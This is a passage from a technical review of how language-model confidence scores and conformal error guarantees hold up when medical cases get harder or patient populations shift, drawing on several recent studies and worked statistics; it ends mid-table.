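Suppose the developers accept up to 10% wrong answers and choose a confidence threshold of 0.8. On both harder sets, the error rate is well above that limit. If only the confidence scale has shifted, raising the threshold to 0.95 brings the error rate back within the limit, but the system then answers only 20% of questions. If confidence no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, 70% of answers are wrong at every threshold, and the only safe choice is not to answer such questions.

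Calibration and pooled AUROC can both miss that a model's confidence no longer ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. A model that gave every question in the last column a confidence of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, because 30% of its answers are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Pooling easy and hard cases also hides the problem. The first and last columns together have an AUROC of 0.64, which looks like a weak but usable signal even though all of it comes from the easy questions and the difference between the two sets.

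### Confidence that falls too slowly

When confidence falls less than accuracy does on harder cases, the same confidence score corresponds to a lower chance of being right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, using a task whose difficulty they could calculate. They told models a person's sex and the age the person had already reached, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the actual probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%.

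Across six sets of questions, none of them medical, eleven models averaged 88% stated confidence but only 79% accuracy. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, such as school science questions. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it only partly tracks changes in accuracy.

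Some models lower their confidence more than others as cases get harder. In the lifespan task, the overconfidence of six ordinary chat models grew by about 7 percentage points for every 10 points of added difficulty, so their confidence fell only about a quarter as much as their accuracy. For five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, overconfidence grew by less than 2 points, so their confidence fell about five-sixths as much as their accuracy. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

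If confidence falls too slowly as cases get harder, a threshold set on easy cases is too loose for hard ones, and one set on hard cases is too strict for easy ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured both effects outside medicine, using language models as judges to choose the better of two chatbot answers. A choice was correct if it matched human preferences. Each judge compared the answers in both orders, and the system averaged the two probabilities to reduce any bias towards the answer shown first. It accepted a verdict only if the average was far enough from 50%.

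Badshah and colleagues chose each threshold with a conformal method, so that at most 10% of accepted verdicts would be wrong. They used 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter judge on the easiest benchmark, RewardBench, and a harder one, MT-Bench.

| Threshold chosen on | Tested on | Verdicts accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
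| RewardBench (easier) | RewardBench | 98.2% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench (easier) | MT-Bench | 98.0% | 19.3% |
| MT-Bench (harder) | MT-Bench | 50.6% | 10.0% |
| MT-Bench (harder) | RewardBench | 67.4% | 3.5% |

On RewardBench, the judge was wrong 10.6% of the time without a threshold, so rejecting a few verdicts was enough to meet the target. On MT-Bench, it was wrong 21.6% of the time, and the threshold from RewardBench barely lowered that rate. Across four judges, thresholds from RewardBench led to error rates of 14.9% to 20.3% on the two harder benchmarks, while thresholds from the harder benchmarks led to error rates of 3.5% to 6.7% on RewardBench. Thresholds transferred between the two harder benchmarks, which were about equally difficult, led to error rates of 7.9% to 12.2%.

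The threshold failed because the judge's confidence scale shifted. Confidence still had an AUROC of 0.729 on MT-Bench, and a threshold fitted there met the target. The conformal method's guarantee did not hold under this shift because it assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, and calibrating on an easier benchmark violates that assumption.

A threshold that is too strict makes people check verdicts the system could have handled, which is extra work they can see, whereas one that is too loose lets through errors that nobody checks. A hospital that has to use a threshold set elsewhere should therefore prefer one set on harder cases than its own.

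But *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows a limit to that preference. The experiment tested small open models on school science questions, again with a 10% error target, and divided the questions into easy, medium and hard according to the model's uncertainty. With a threshold set using the hard questions, the system answered none of the easy ones, although the model got more than 99% of those right.

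Salem and colleagues attribute this to an overly strict threshold, but that cannot be the whole reason. Every easy question had lower uncertainty than every hard one, so a threshold that accepted even one hard question would have accepted all the easy ones. More likely, no threshold on the hard questions met the target, in which case the method abstains on every question. Calibrating on hard cases is cautious, but it can produce a system that never answers.

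In the opposite direction, a threshold set on the easy questions led the system to answer none of the hard ones. Salem and colleagues caution that this apparent safety follows almost automatically from their definition of difficulty, since "hard" meant a level of uncertainty that the threshold was bound to reject. When they repeated the test with difficulty defined by a different model's score, Qwen3-4B answered some of the hard questions, and 23.3% of those answers were wrong. The second test is closer to a hospital's situation, because patients do not arrive sorted by the model's confidence.

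A smaller shift raised the error less than the easy-to-hard test did. When hard questions rose from a third of the total to half, the average error among Qwen3-4B's answers rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, which left almost no margin below the 10% target. The error exceeded 10% in 47% of random splits of the data, up from 11% before the shift. With difficulty defined by another model, it exceeded 10% in 31% of splits.

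### When confidence no longer ranks the answers

The clearest evidence in medicine that confidence can stop ranking cases correctly comes from *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Some systems search the medical literature only when the model's confidence is low, because searching takes time and irrelevant passages can mislead the model. The study tested whether low confidence picks out the questions on which searching helps.

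The study used 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks. Its main model, Qwen2.5-32B, first answered each question unaided. The model's confidence was the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely options. If the gap reached the threshold, the system kept the answer. Otherwise, it added the five most similar documents from a collection of 10,000 to the prompt, and the model answered again.

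| | US licensing exam | Health and biology | Specialist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10 | 10 |
| Right without searching | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Right when always searching | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |

Higher confidence was a good sign that an answer was correct on questions where searching made little difference, but it was no guide at all on those where searching helped most. On the specialist questions, searching corrected about five wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong.

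She and her colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on the test questions themselves and reported the best result. This favours the adaptive system, because no hospital could choose a threshold this way without already knowing the right answers. Even so, the best threshold for the specialist questions was 1, at which the system searches every time.

#### Other signals and corrections

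Other measures of confidence did no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, three signals from the answer probabilities and one from the model's stated confidence had AUROCs of about 0.39. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.522, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

An AUROC below 0.5 would mean that higher confidence goes with wrong answers, and She and colleagues describe these signals in that way. The evidence for this is weak. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, and the test has m right answers and n wrong ones, the measured AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

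√[(m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)]

With 74 right answers among 500, the AUROC of an uninformative signal has a standard deviation of 0.036, so values between about 0.43 and 0.57 are compatible with a signal that carries no information. With about 30 right answers among 200, the standard deviation is 0.057, and 0.39 is close to the edge of what chance would produce. For the same confidence gap, She and colleagues report 0.506, 0.45 and 0.391 in different analyses, which fits an uninformative signal better than one that tends to be higher for wrong answers.

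The paper then tests ways to correct the confidence gap. Its five strategies appear to be the uncorrected gap and four corrected versions. Reversing the order gave an AUROC of 0.494. Rescaling the ranks left it at 0.506, because AUROC depends only on the order. Giving more weight to questions that resembled the licensing exam gave 0.503, because the specialist questions all looked about equally unfamiliar. Combining the methods gave the best result, 0.507. Weighting by resemblance also lowered the AUROC on the health and biology questions from 0.891 to 0.160.

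#### How much is luck?

Some of the lost ranking comes from the multiple-choice format. Suppose the model either can solve a question or guesses at random among ten options. An accuracy of 14.8% then means that it solved about 5% of the questions and guessed right on another 9.5%. Nearly two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses, which no confidence signal could distinguish from wrong ones. Even a signal that perfectly identified the questions the model could solve would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

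Luck explains much less for stronger models. She and colleagues gave 200 questions from each benchmark to five larger models and asked them to state their confidence.

| | Licensing exam, right | Licensing exam, AUROC | Specialist, right | Specialist, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
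| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

By the same reasoning, a perfect confidence signal could have reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.96 on the specialist questions with these models. All five fell far short, so most of the failure must come from the confidence signal itself.

She and colleagues conclude that the pattern recurs in all five models, but the table supports this for only three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 ranked their answers poorly even on the licensing exam, so harder questions cannot explain their results. The exam result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is uncertain, however, because the model made only eight errors. Qwen3.7-Plus still ranked its answers weakly on the specialist questions, with an AUROC of 0.614, which is too high to be explained by chance. Models can therefore lose only part of their ranking ability, and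 higher accuracy does not guarantee a better ranking. The comparison included no models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

#### What the lost ranking costs

For Qwen2.5-32B, losing the ranking reduced the search system's accuracy only slightly. With perfect confidence, the system would have searched only when its first answer was wrong, and about 28% of its answers would have been right, compared with 26% when it always searched. Always searching is sensible for questions this hard, and She and colleagues recommend it whenever nobody has checked how well confidence works on the cases in question. But neither policy is accurate enough for a clinic to rely on.

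The lost ranking matters much more when a threshold determines which answers reach a patient without review. With an AUROC near 0.5, the answers above any threshold are about as accurate as the rest, so a clinic could not make the system safe by deferring low-confidence cases. It would have to recognise specialist questions in some other way and keep the system from answering them. She and her colleagues suggest signals that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as a separate estimate of difficulty or a check on how well the document collection covers the topic.

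The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the searched documents were licensing-exam material, which suited only one of the three benchmarks. A specialist collection might have made searching more useful, but it could not have improved the model's confidence in its first answer.

### What better calibration repairs

Training can improve a model's stated confidence, and *Just how sure are you?* tests how far the improvement extends to harder cases. It trained two small models that answer questions about medical images, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to give better confidence ratings. Each training question had four versions, with the real image or a black one and with the original or altered answer options. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. Training also penalised the model when its confidence and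 accuracy changed by different amounts between versions, and discouraged changes to its answers.

The table shows MedGemma before and after training.

| | Images like those in training | Different images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70.5% → 80.5% | 45.5% → 46.3% | 23.8% → 23.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.656 → 0.184 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

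In one analysis, an assistant made a recommendation only if the model rated its confidence at 6 or more out of 10. On the hardest images, the untrained MedGemma made 76 wrong recommendations per 100 patients, because almost all of its wrong answers met the threshold. The trained model made 25. Training reduced Qwen2-VL's wrong recommendations from 80 to 20 per 100 patients.

Wrong recommendations fell because the trained MedGemma made fewer recommendations overall. Training lowered its confidence on the hardest images as a group, but that confidence had an AUROC of 0.514, so the answers it still offered were about as likely to be wrong as those it withheld. At an accuracy of 23.4%, 25 wrong recommendations would come with about 8 right ones, so about three in four would still be wrong.

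This is still an improvement, because clinicians would have to deal with far fewer wrong suggestions. On images like those in training, the system remained useful, making 71 right and 3 wrong recommendations per 100 patients. Its calibration error on these images rose slightly because the model's confidence became too low, averaging about 64% when 80.5% of its answers were right. A lower threshold would have allowed more recommendations on these images, but also more wrong ones on the hardest images.

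On the hardest images, both models scored between 19% and 24%, while guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%. Their correct answers were therefore probably luck, and no confidence training could have taught the models to rank them above the wrong ones. These results therefore cannot be used to judge whether training can restore a model's ability to rank its answers by confidence. A better test would be a model such as Qwen3.7-Plus, which answers over half of a hard set correctly but ranks its answers poorly.

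A higher AUROC is not always an improvement. Without the part of the training that protected MedGemma's answers, the AUROC on the hardest images rose to 0.613, but accuracy fell to 12.1%.

### Missing and conflicting information

A case can be hard because it requires specialist knowledge, because the patient's record lacks a key test, or because the findings point to different diagnoses. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) varied the last two conditions separately in 45 invented cases of memory problems. The cases ranged from strong evidence for Alzheimer-type disease to strong evidence for cognitive impairment caused by depression, and the information was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave GPT-4.1 nano each case with three wordings of the prompt, and the model had to choose between the two diagnoses and state its confidence.

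Missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points after adjustment for the strength of the evidence. Conflicting information had almost no effect on its confidence. The model's overall accuracy was 93.5% and its AUROC was 0.876, but five of its seven errors occurred in moderately strong Alzheimer cases with some signs of depression. On these cases, it got 4 of 9 answers right, with an average confidence of 72.8%.

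In moderately strong depression cases with missing information, the model got all nine right with an average confidence of 71.1%. Going by these averages, a threshold of 72% would defer many cases that the model always got right and let through many that it mostly got wrong. But the nine answers in the worst group came from only three cases, so the finding needs testing in larger samples and does not establish an error rate.

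Nazzal also ran the cases on GPT-5.5, which made no errors. Its average confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident. The AUROC is undefined because there were no wrong answers. Researchers need harder cases to test whether stronger models' confidence can warn of errors.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first added notes to the questions, such as a warning that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its confidence remained slightly below its accuracy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were overconfident.

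The notes are a weak test of missing information because the clinical details were all still there, so a model could ignore the notes and lose nothing. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as a failure. The models differed considerably in how often they chose this option, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

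That is closer to a real hazard, because a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses may leave out the true one. But the patient's description was again complete, so a model could work out the missing diagnosis and still score badly for not choosing "insufficient information". The experiment tests whether a model can reject every diagnosis offered, and is a weaker test of whether it notices a gap in the patient's record.

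### Exam difficulty and bedside difficulty

A benchmark can be hard because it requires rare knowledge or offers ten plausible options. Nazzal's worst cases had neither feature, since they involved telling Alzheimer's disease from depression, a common problem in older patients. Michael and colleagues note that tasks people find difficult can be easy for language models, and vice versa. Salem and colleagues' results changed when they used a different model to define difficulty. A hospital therefore cannot use a label such as "specialist" or "complex" to predict where its own system will fail.

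Hospital records suggest that cases that are difficult for a model may be common. ClinicLLM, the New York readmission model, ranked patients by risk much less accurately among those over 60 or with many illnesses than among younger and healthier patients. Its score was a predicted risk, not confidence in an answer, so the result doesn't show that confidence would fail for the same patients. If confidence did fail for them, a threshold would work worst for people who make up much of a hospital's caseload.

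Exams differ from clinical work in ways that could make the results above too pessimistic or too optimistic. The specialist benchmark contains only hard questions, while a clinic also sees many routine cases, so a clinic's overall error rate should be lower. Clinicians can also make a case easier by ordering another test or asking the patient a question. On the other hand, an exam question comes with a complete description of the case and a list of options that includes the right answer. A patient's first message to a chatbot has neither, and a model without options to compare may be confident in a diagnosis that no exam would have listed.

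The benchmarks are therefore good evidence that confidence can stop ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but poor evidence of how often this will happen in a particular clinic. A hospital can measure this by collecting answers that clinicians have checked, grouping them by features such as age, number of illnesses and urgency, and calculating the AUROC of confidence within each group. She and colleagues suggest distrusting confidence as a guide if the AUROC is below 0.55. In small groups, however, an uninformative signal can exceed that threshold by chance. Its AUROC can be as high as 0.61 with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and about 0.56 with 200 of each.

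## What statistical guarantees promise when the data change

Conformal methods use a hospital's checked cases to choose a threshold whose error rate has a proven upper limit. They work with any model, even one with badly calibrated probabilities. The proof depends on one assumption about the data, called exchangeability, which a change in patients, notes or equipment can break.

### From calibration cases to a threshold

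Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, corrects the developers' mistake. Their threshold caught nine of their ten patients with the condition but could be expected to catch only 82% of new ones, because two of the eleven gaps around the ten scores were below it. Setting the threshold at the lowest score leaves one gap below it and raises the expected sensitivity to 10/11, or 91%. In general, with n calibration cases and a tolerated error rate α, the method leaves at most α × (n + 1) gaps below the threshold. With a 10% error rate and fewer than nine cases, even one gap is too many, so the system has to flag everyone.

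The same procedure can limit how often a list of possible diagnoses leaves out the correct one. Developers score each calibration case as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. They choose a cut-off that is above about 90% of these scores. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score, calculated the same way, is below the cut-off. Coverage is the share of patients whose list includes the correct diagnosis.

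Conformal risk control extends the idea to any loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the threshold becomes stricter. CARE, the system that flags unsupported sentences in draft medical summaries, counts a loss of 1 for a document if at least one unsupported sentence escapes a flag, and 0 otherwise. Bedi and colleagues choose the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while satisfying

n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

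where n is the number of calibration documents and R is their average loss. With 350 documents and an α of 0.15, at most 51 may contain a missed error, because (51 + 1) / 351 is 0.148 and (52 + 1) / 351 is 0.151.

The extra 1 counts the next document as an error in advance. Suppose we could see the losses on all 351 documents, the 350 used for calibration and the next one, and chose the loosest threshold that kept their average loss at or below 15%. The rule's threshold is never looser than that one, because the extra 1 already allows for the worst possible loss on the next document. If the documents are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next document is equally likely to be any of the 351, so its expected loss is also at most 15%. Exchangeability fails if the next document comes from another hospital or a new AI scribe whose notes differ from the old ones.

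### What the limit covers

The 15% limit applies to the average error rate over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one. As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains, the error rate for a particular calibration set can exceed the target without contradicting the theorem. If scores never tied, thresholds from different sets of 350 documents would have true error rates averaging 14.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. A little under half would exceed 15%, though rarely by more than four points.

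Learn-Then-Test, a stricter procedure, limits the error rate at the hospital's own threshold with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. For each candidate threshold, developers calculate how likely calibration results this good would be if the true error rate were above the target, and keep the threshold only if that chance is at most 5%. At a 15% target, this takes at least 19 documents even if the system makes no errors, because the chance of no errors in 19 documents at an error rate of 15% is 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%.

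Both limits are also averages over patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. A method could cover 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients and still meet a 90% target. In the paper's experiment with images of seven skin conditions, overall coverage met its target, but the method covered harmless moles too often and melanoma too seldom.

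The imbalance can be much larger. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 hospitals. For each patient, the method returned a set containing "dies", "survives", both or neither. With one of the models, the set included the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, against a target of 90%, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a system that answered "survives" for everyone would nearly have met the target.

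Neither AUROC nor overall coverage would have shown this. When You and colleagues multiplied the model's odds of death by four and recalibrated, the ranking of patients stayed the same and overall coverage barely changed, but the method now covered 59.3% of deaths. When they divided the odds by four, it covered 2.4%.

The limit also does not apply to the definite, single-label answers that a clinician would act on. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a test with two possible results can reach 90% coverage by giving 80% of patients one correct label, 10% both labels, and 10% one wrong label. It can also reach 90% by giving 90% of patients both labels and 10% one wrong label, in which case every definite answer is wrong. A hospital that wants to limit errors among definite answers has to calibrate that error rate directly, as Badshah and colleagues did for their chatbot judges.

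Averages can also hide differences between hospitals, because too little coverage at one can cancel out too much at another. You et al. set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. With all hospitals pooled, this narrowed the gap between the target and coverage in the worse-covered group by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points for all three models. When they calculated this gap within each hospital and averaged the results, it narrowed by only 0.45 and 0.04 points for two models and widened by 0.23 points for the third. None of these three changes was distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple comparisons.

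### CARE and its margin of safety

CARE also looks for omissions. It shows the clinician a sentence from the source document if the judge model's ratings of the sentence's importance and of its absence from the summary both meet their thresholds. The loss is the share of a document's true omissions that CARE does not show. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated absence threshold, the loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, because the second condition hid sentences that the first would have shown. They therefore tested 441 pairs of thresholds with Learn-Then-Test, starting with the pairs that show the most sentences and stopping at the first failure. Of the pairs that passed, CARE uses the one that gives clinicians the least to read.

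The table shows averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test documents, with a 15% target for both kinds of error.

| | Clinic conversations | Hospital stays | Chest X-ray reports | Discharge summaries | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence | 12.2% | 12.5% | 5.7% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Summary sentences flagged | 13.7% | 13.5% | 24.4% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
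| Omissions not shown, average share per document | 5.7% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Source sentences shown | 29.3% | 62.0% | 26.4% | 65.7% | 72.2% |

All ten error rates are below 15%, but for the three kinds of long document the clinician would have to reread most of the source. Even then, 56% to 94% of the long documents had at least one omission that CARE did not show, because the target applies to the average share of omissions missed, not to the share of documents with a missed omission.

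GPT-5 labelled the calibration data, so the limits apply to errors as labelled by GPT-5. Two clinicians relabelled some of the documents. On 15 clinic conversations, CARE failed to show 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The judge, GPT-5-mini, belongs to the same model family as the labeller and may overlook the same errors. In these conversations, GPT-5 missed 19 sentences that a clinician had marked as unsupported, and GPT-5-mini rated 7 of them as fully supported. When Bedi and colleagues simulated labelling errors concentrated on sentences that the judge also accepted, the share of discharge summaries with an unflagged error rose from 12.8% to 27.1%.

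#### Thresholds moved between datasets

Bedi and colleagues also applied the omission thresholds fitted on each dataset, unchanged, to the other four. The loss stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and reached 15.5% when they applied thresholds from the discharge summaries to the hospital stays.

This result does not show that the guarantee survives a shift, because the thresholds started below the 15% limit. Learn-Then-Test requires 95% confidence and stops at the first failure, which leaves a margin below the target. On their own datasets, the thresholds had losses of only 2.1% to 10.3%. In eight of the 20 transfers, the borrowed thresholds missed more than the local ones, by up to 5.2 percentage points. Increases like these would have broken the limit if the local thresholds had already been at 15%. Chest X-ray reports were also an easy case because they are short and their summaries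 leave out little, so every borrowed threshold had a loss below 1% there.

The flags for unsupported sentences failed a milder test. When the researchers calibrated on short discharge summaries and tested on long ones, 17.5% contained an unflagged error, compared with 12.7% when they ignored length. When they calibrated on long summaries and tested on short ones, no dataset exceeded 12.2%. Longer summaries have more sentences that could be wrong, and a single unflagged error counts as a failure. If 0.8% of sentences were unflagged errors and these occurred independently, 14.8% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one, as would 27.5% of 40-sentence summaries. The loss for the omission thresholds stayed at or below 9.0% in both directions, partly because of the same margin and partly because this loss measures a share, so it does not automatically grow with length.

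Thresholds transferred without such a margin have done much worse. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), thresholds for tasks outside medicine, such as answering trivia questions, missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 runs on new datasets. The average error before filtering was between 40% and 84%, and the two runs that met the target answered almost nothing. Learn-Then-Test does not protect against harder cases either. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) applied it to medical exam questions arranged in a shifted order, such as easy to hard, and the error rate exceeded the 20% target in all ten runs.

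### A separate limit for each class

When only the mix of cases changes, a separate threshold for each class of case can preserve the limit. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) tested this with CERTA, a procedure that lets a compressed language model stand in for the full version. The compressed model accepts or rejects facts extracted from patients' case reports. Its decision stands if the gap between its raw scores for "accept" and "reject" passes a threshold. Otherwise, the full model decides.

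CERTA's target was that at most 5% of the decisions that stand should differ from the full model's. It therefore limits disagreement with that model, not clinical error. If both versions make the same mistake, it counts as a success.

Lazem and Teahan calibrated eleven models on 1,250 decisions each. They then varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50% without changing the thresholds, and measured how often the standing decisions differed from the full model's.

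| Share of rejections | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, worst model | 9.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| One threshold, average model | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| One threshold per decision, worst model | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| One threshold per decision, average model | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

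With a single threshold, at least one model exceeded the 5% target for disagreement with its full version at every mix of acceptances and rejections. Only two of the eleven models ever did so, OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama-3-70B. OpenBioLLM-70B disagreed with its full version on about 2.4% of acceptances but about 17% of rejections. It made only 91 rejections in calibration, so they hardly affected its average disagreement. When half of the decisions are rejections, that average approaches 10%. Llama-3-70B disagreed more on acceptances and exceeded the target when rejections made up 30% or less of decisions.

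Separate thresholds send more cases to the full model. At the confidence level that Lazem and Teahan chose, a class needs at least 135 calibration decisions with no disagreements to meet a 5% target. OpenBioLLM had only 91 rejections, so no threshold could meet the target, and the full model had to decide every case that the compressed one would have rejected. Two other models also had all their rejections sent to the full model, one because it had made only four in calibration and the other because too many of them differed from the full model's decisions.

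The test changed how often the model rejects but kept the same kinds of decisions in each class. A real change in prevalence would alter the mix of decisions within each class. In the worked example, the PPV of an alert fell sharply when the condition became rarer, so a limit on errors among alerts would have failed. To hold under a pure prevalence shift, a limit has to apply to sensitivity and specificity, with classes defined by the patient's true condition.

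Setting error limits separately for each true condition makes predictions less informative when a condition is rare or hard to recognise. You and colleagues calibrated by outcome and predicted risk together, which raised the coverage of deaths from 16.1% to 90.8%. But the method returned both "dies" and "survives" for 63.7% of patients, which gives a doctor no useful information.

Developers also have to know which classes need protection. According to *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), the class with the worst coverage at a new site need not have been rare in the original data, and it can vary with the model. The paper's method defers cases according to their class, and it kept coverage above 95% for the worst class in all eight tests on skin images. That figure counts only the images the system did not defer, and deferring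 more images makes it easier to reach.

### Coverage in a new population

Coverage can fall sharply when a model is used on patients unlike those in its calibration set. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease in data from a hospital in Vellore, India, where 62.5% of the patients had it. Eniolade used 60 of these patients to set thresholds for 90% coverage. On other patients from Vellore, coverage was between 80% and 98% across the five models. On 97 patients from Boston, 23.7% of whom had the disease, coverage was between 21% and 25%.

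Eniolade presents this as a stress test, and it was a harsh one. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore, and the models' AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing. One model gave every Boston patient the same label and was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the accuracy it would get by calling everyone diseased, since 23.7% had the disease.

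New calibration data would have restored coverage, but not the models' usefulness. If a score carries no information and 23.7% of patients have the disease, a method with 90% coverage can rule out the disease for at most 42% of patients, and the rest get both labels. Methods that keep adjusting the error target as outcomes arrive face the same trade-off. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of business data from the COVID-19 period, such a method restored coverage but made the answers much less informative.

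Mehrtens and colleagues tested recalibration on tissue images, with and without tumour, from five clinics. They trained their networks on images from three clinics, and coverage fell short of the target at the other two. It also failed on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed the proportion showing tumour. After they recalibrated on 1,000 images from the two new clinics, coverage returned to its target.

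The 1,000 images were small patches cut from a collection of only 50 slides, so they came from few patients. The result shows that a new threshold suits other patches from the same slides, but it is weaker evidence that the threshold would suit the clinic's next patient. Mehrtens and colleagues also question whether a clinic with that many labelled images should use them for recalibration rather than to improve the classifier.

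### Correcting for a known difference

A hospital without labelled cases of its own can sometimes adjust the calibration set to resemble its patients. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives a calibration case more weight if similar patients are more common at the hospital than in the calibration set.

Suppose that 80% of the calibration patients are under 70, but only half of the new hospital's patients are. Weighting the calibration patients to match the new hospital counts each younger patient as 0.625 cases and each older patient as 2.5. If a threshold leaves an error in 10% of younger patients' summaries and 30% of older patients', the unweighted error rate is 14%, which is within a 15% limit. The weighted rate is 20%, so weighting leads to a stricter threshold.

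According to *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026), the theorem requires that the relation between a patient's recorded data and the outcome be the same in both populations, and that every kind of patient at the new hospital also occur in the calibration population. The hospital must also know the exact weights, because the guarantee no longer holds exactly with estimated ones.

A prevalence shift violates the first requirement, because the same score then corresponds to a different risk. The hospital should weight by diagnosis instead. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, each calibration patient with the condition gets a weight of 0.2 and each patient without it gets a weight of 1.09. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment when a hospital knows from past records how common each diagnosis is.

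Weights based on recorded data are harder to obtain. A common method trains a classifier to distinguish calibration patients from new ones and derives the weights from its probabilities. If some new patients have few counterparts in the calibration set, a handful of cases get enormous weights and almost entirely determine the threshold. Laghuvarapu and colleagues instead cap the weights and choose them so that the weighted calibration cases match the new population as closely as possible, using a similarity function called a kernel. This reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches. They tested the method on predicting the properties of molecules, though, and a molecule's structure has a more stable relation to its properties than a medical record has to a diagnosis.

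Their theorem bounds the error in coverage, but too loosely to serve as a safety guarantee in a hospital. One term in the bound shrinks only with the square root of the effective number of calibration cases, which is smaller than the actual number when the weights are uneven. In the age example, the weights make 350 documents count as 224 equally weighted ones. At 90% confidence, this term alone allows an error of 41 percentage points, and reducing it to five points would take almost 15,000 effective cases.

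Laghuvarapu and colleagues offer a version of the correction that leaves out new patients with no counterparts in the calibration set. Clinicians would have to decide these cases, the most unusual ones, without it.

A hospital that cannot correct for a shift can still ask how much harm the shift could do. Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that the loss of coverage has an upper limit even if the data are not exchangeable. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* derives a limit for risk control. The expected error at the new site is at most the target plus the total-variation distance between the two populations. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the populations. In the worked example, it is 0.08 when prevalence falls to 2%, 0.04 when the cases become harder, and 0.20 when every score rises by 0.5. With a 15% target, the limits on expected error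 would be 23%, 19% and 35%.

The loosest of these limits is for the shift that a new threshold would completely correct. Like Debeaupuis's shift term, the distance also requires labelled cases from the new hospital, which the hospital could use to choose a new threshold directly.

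## Refitting a threshold with local data

The number of local cases a hospital must label depends on what has changed. The table lists the usual fixes, roughly in order of how many labels they need. L is the log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), and L′ is the corrected value.

| Repair | Formula | What the hospital needs | What it repairs |
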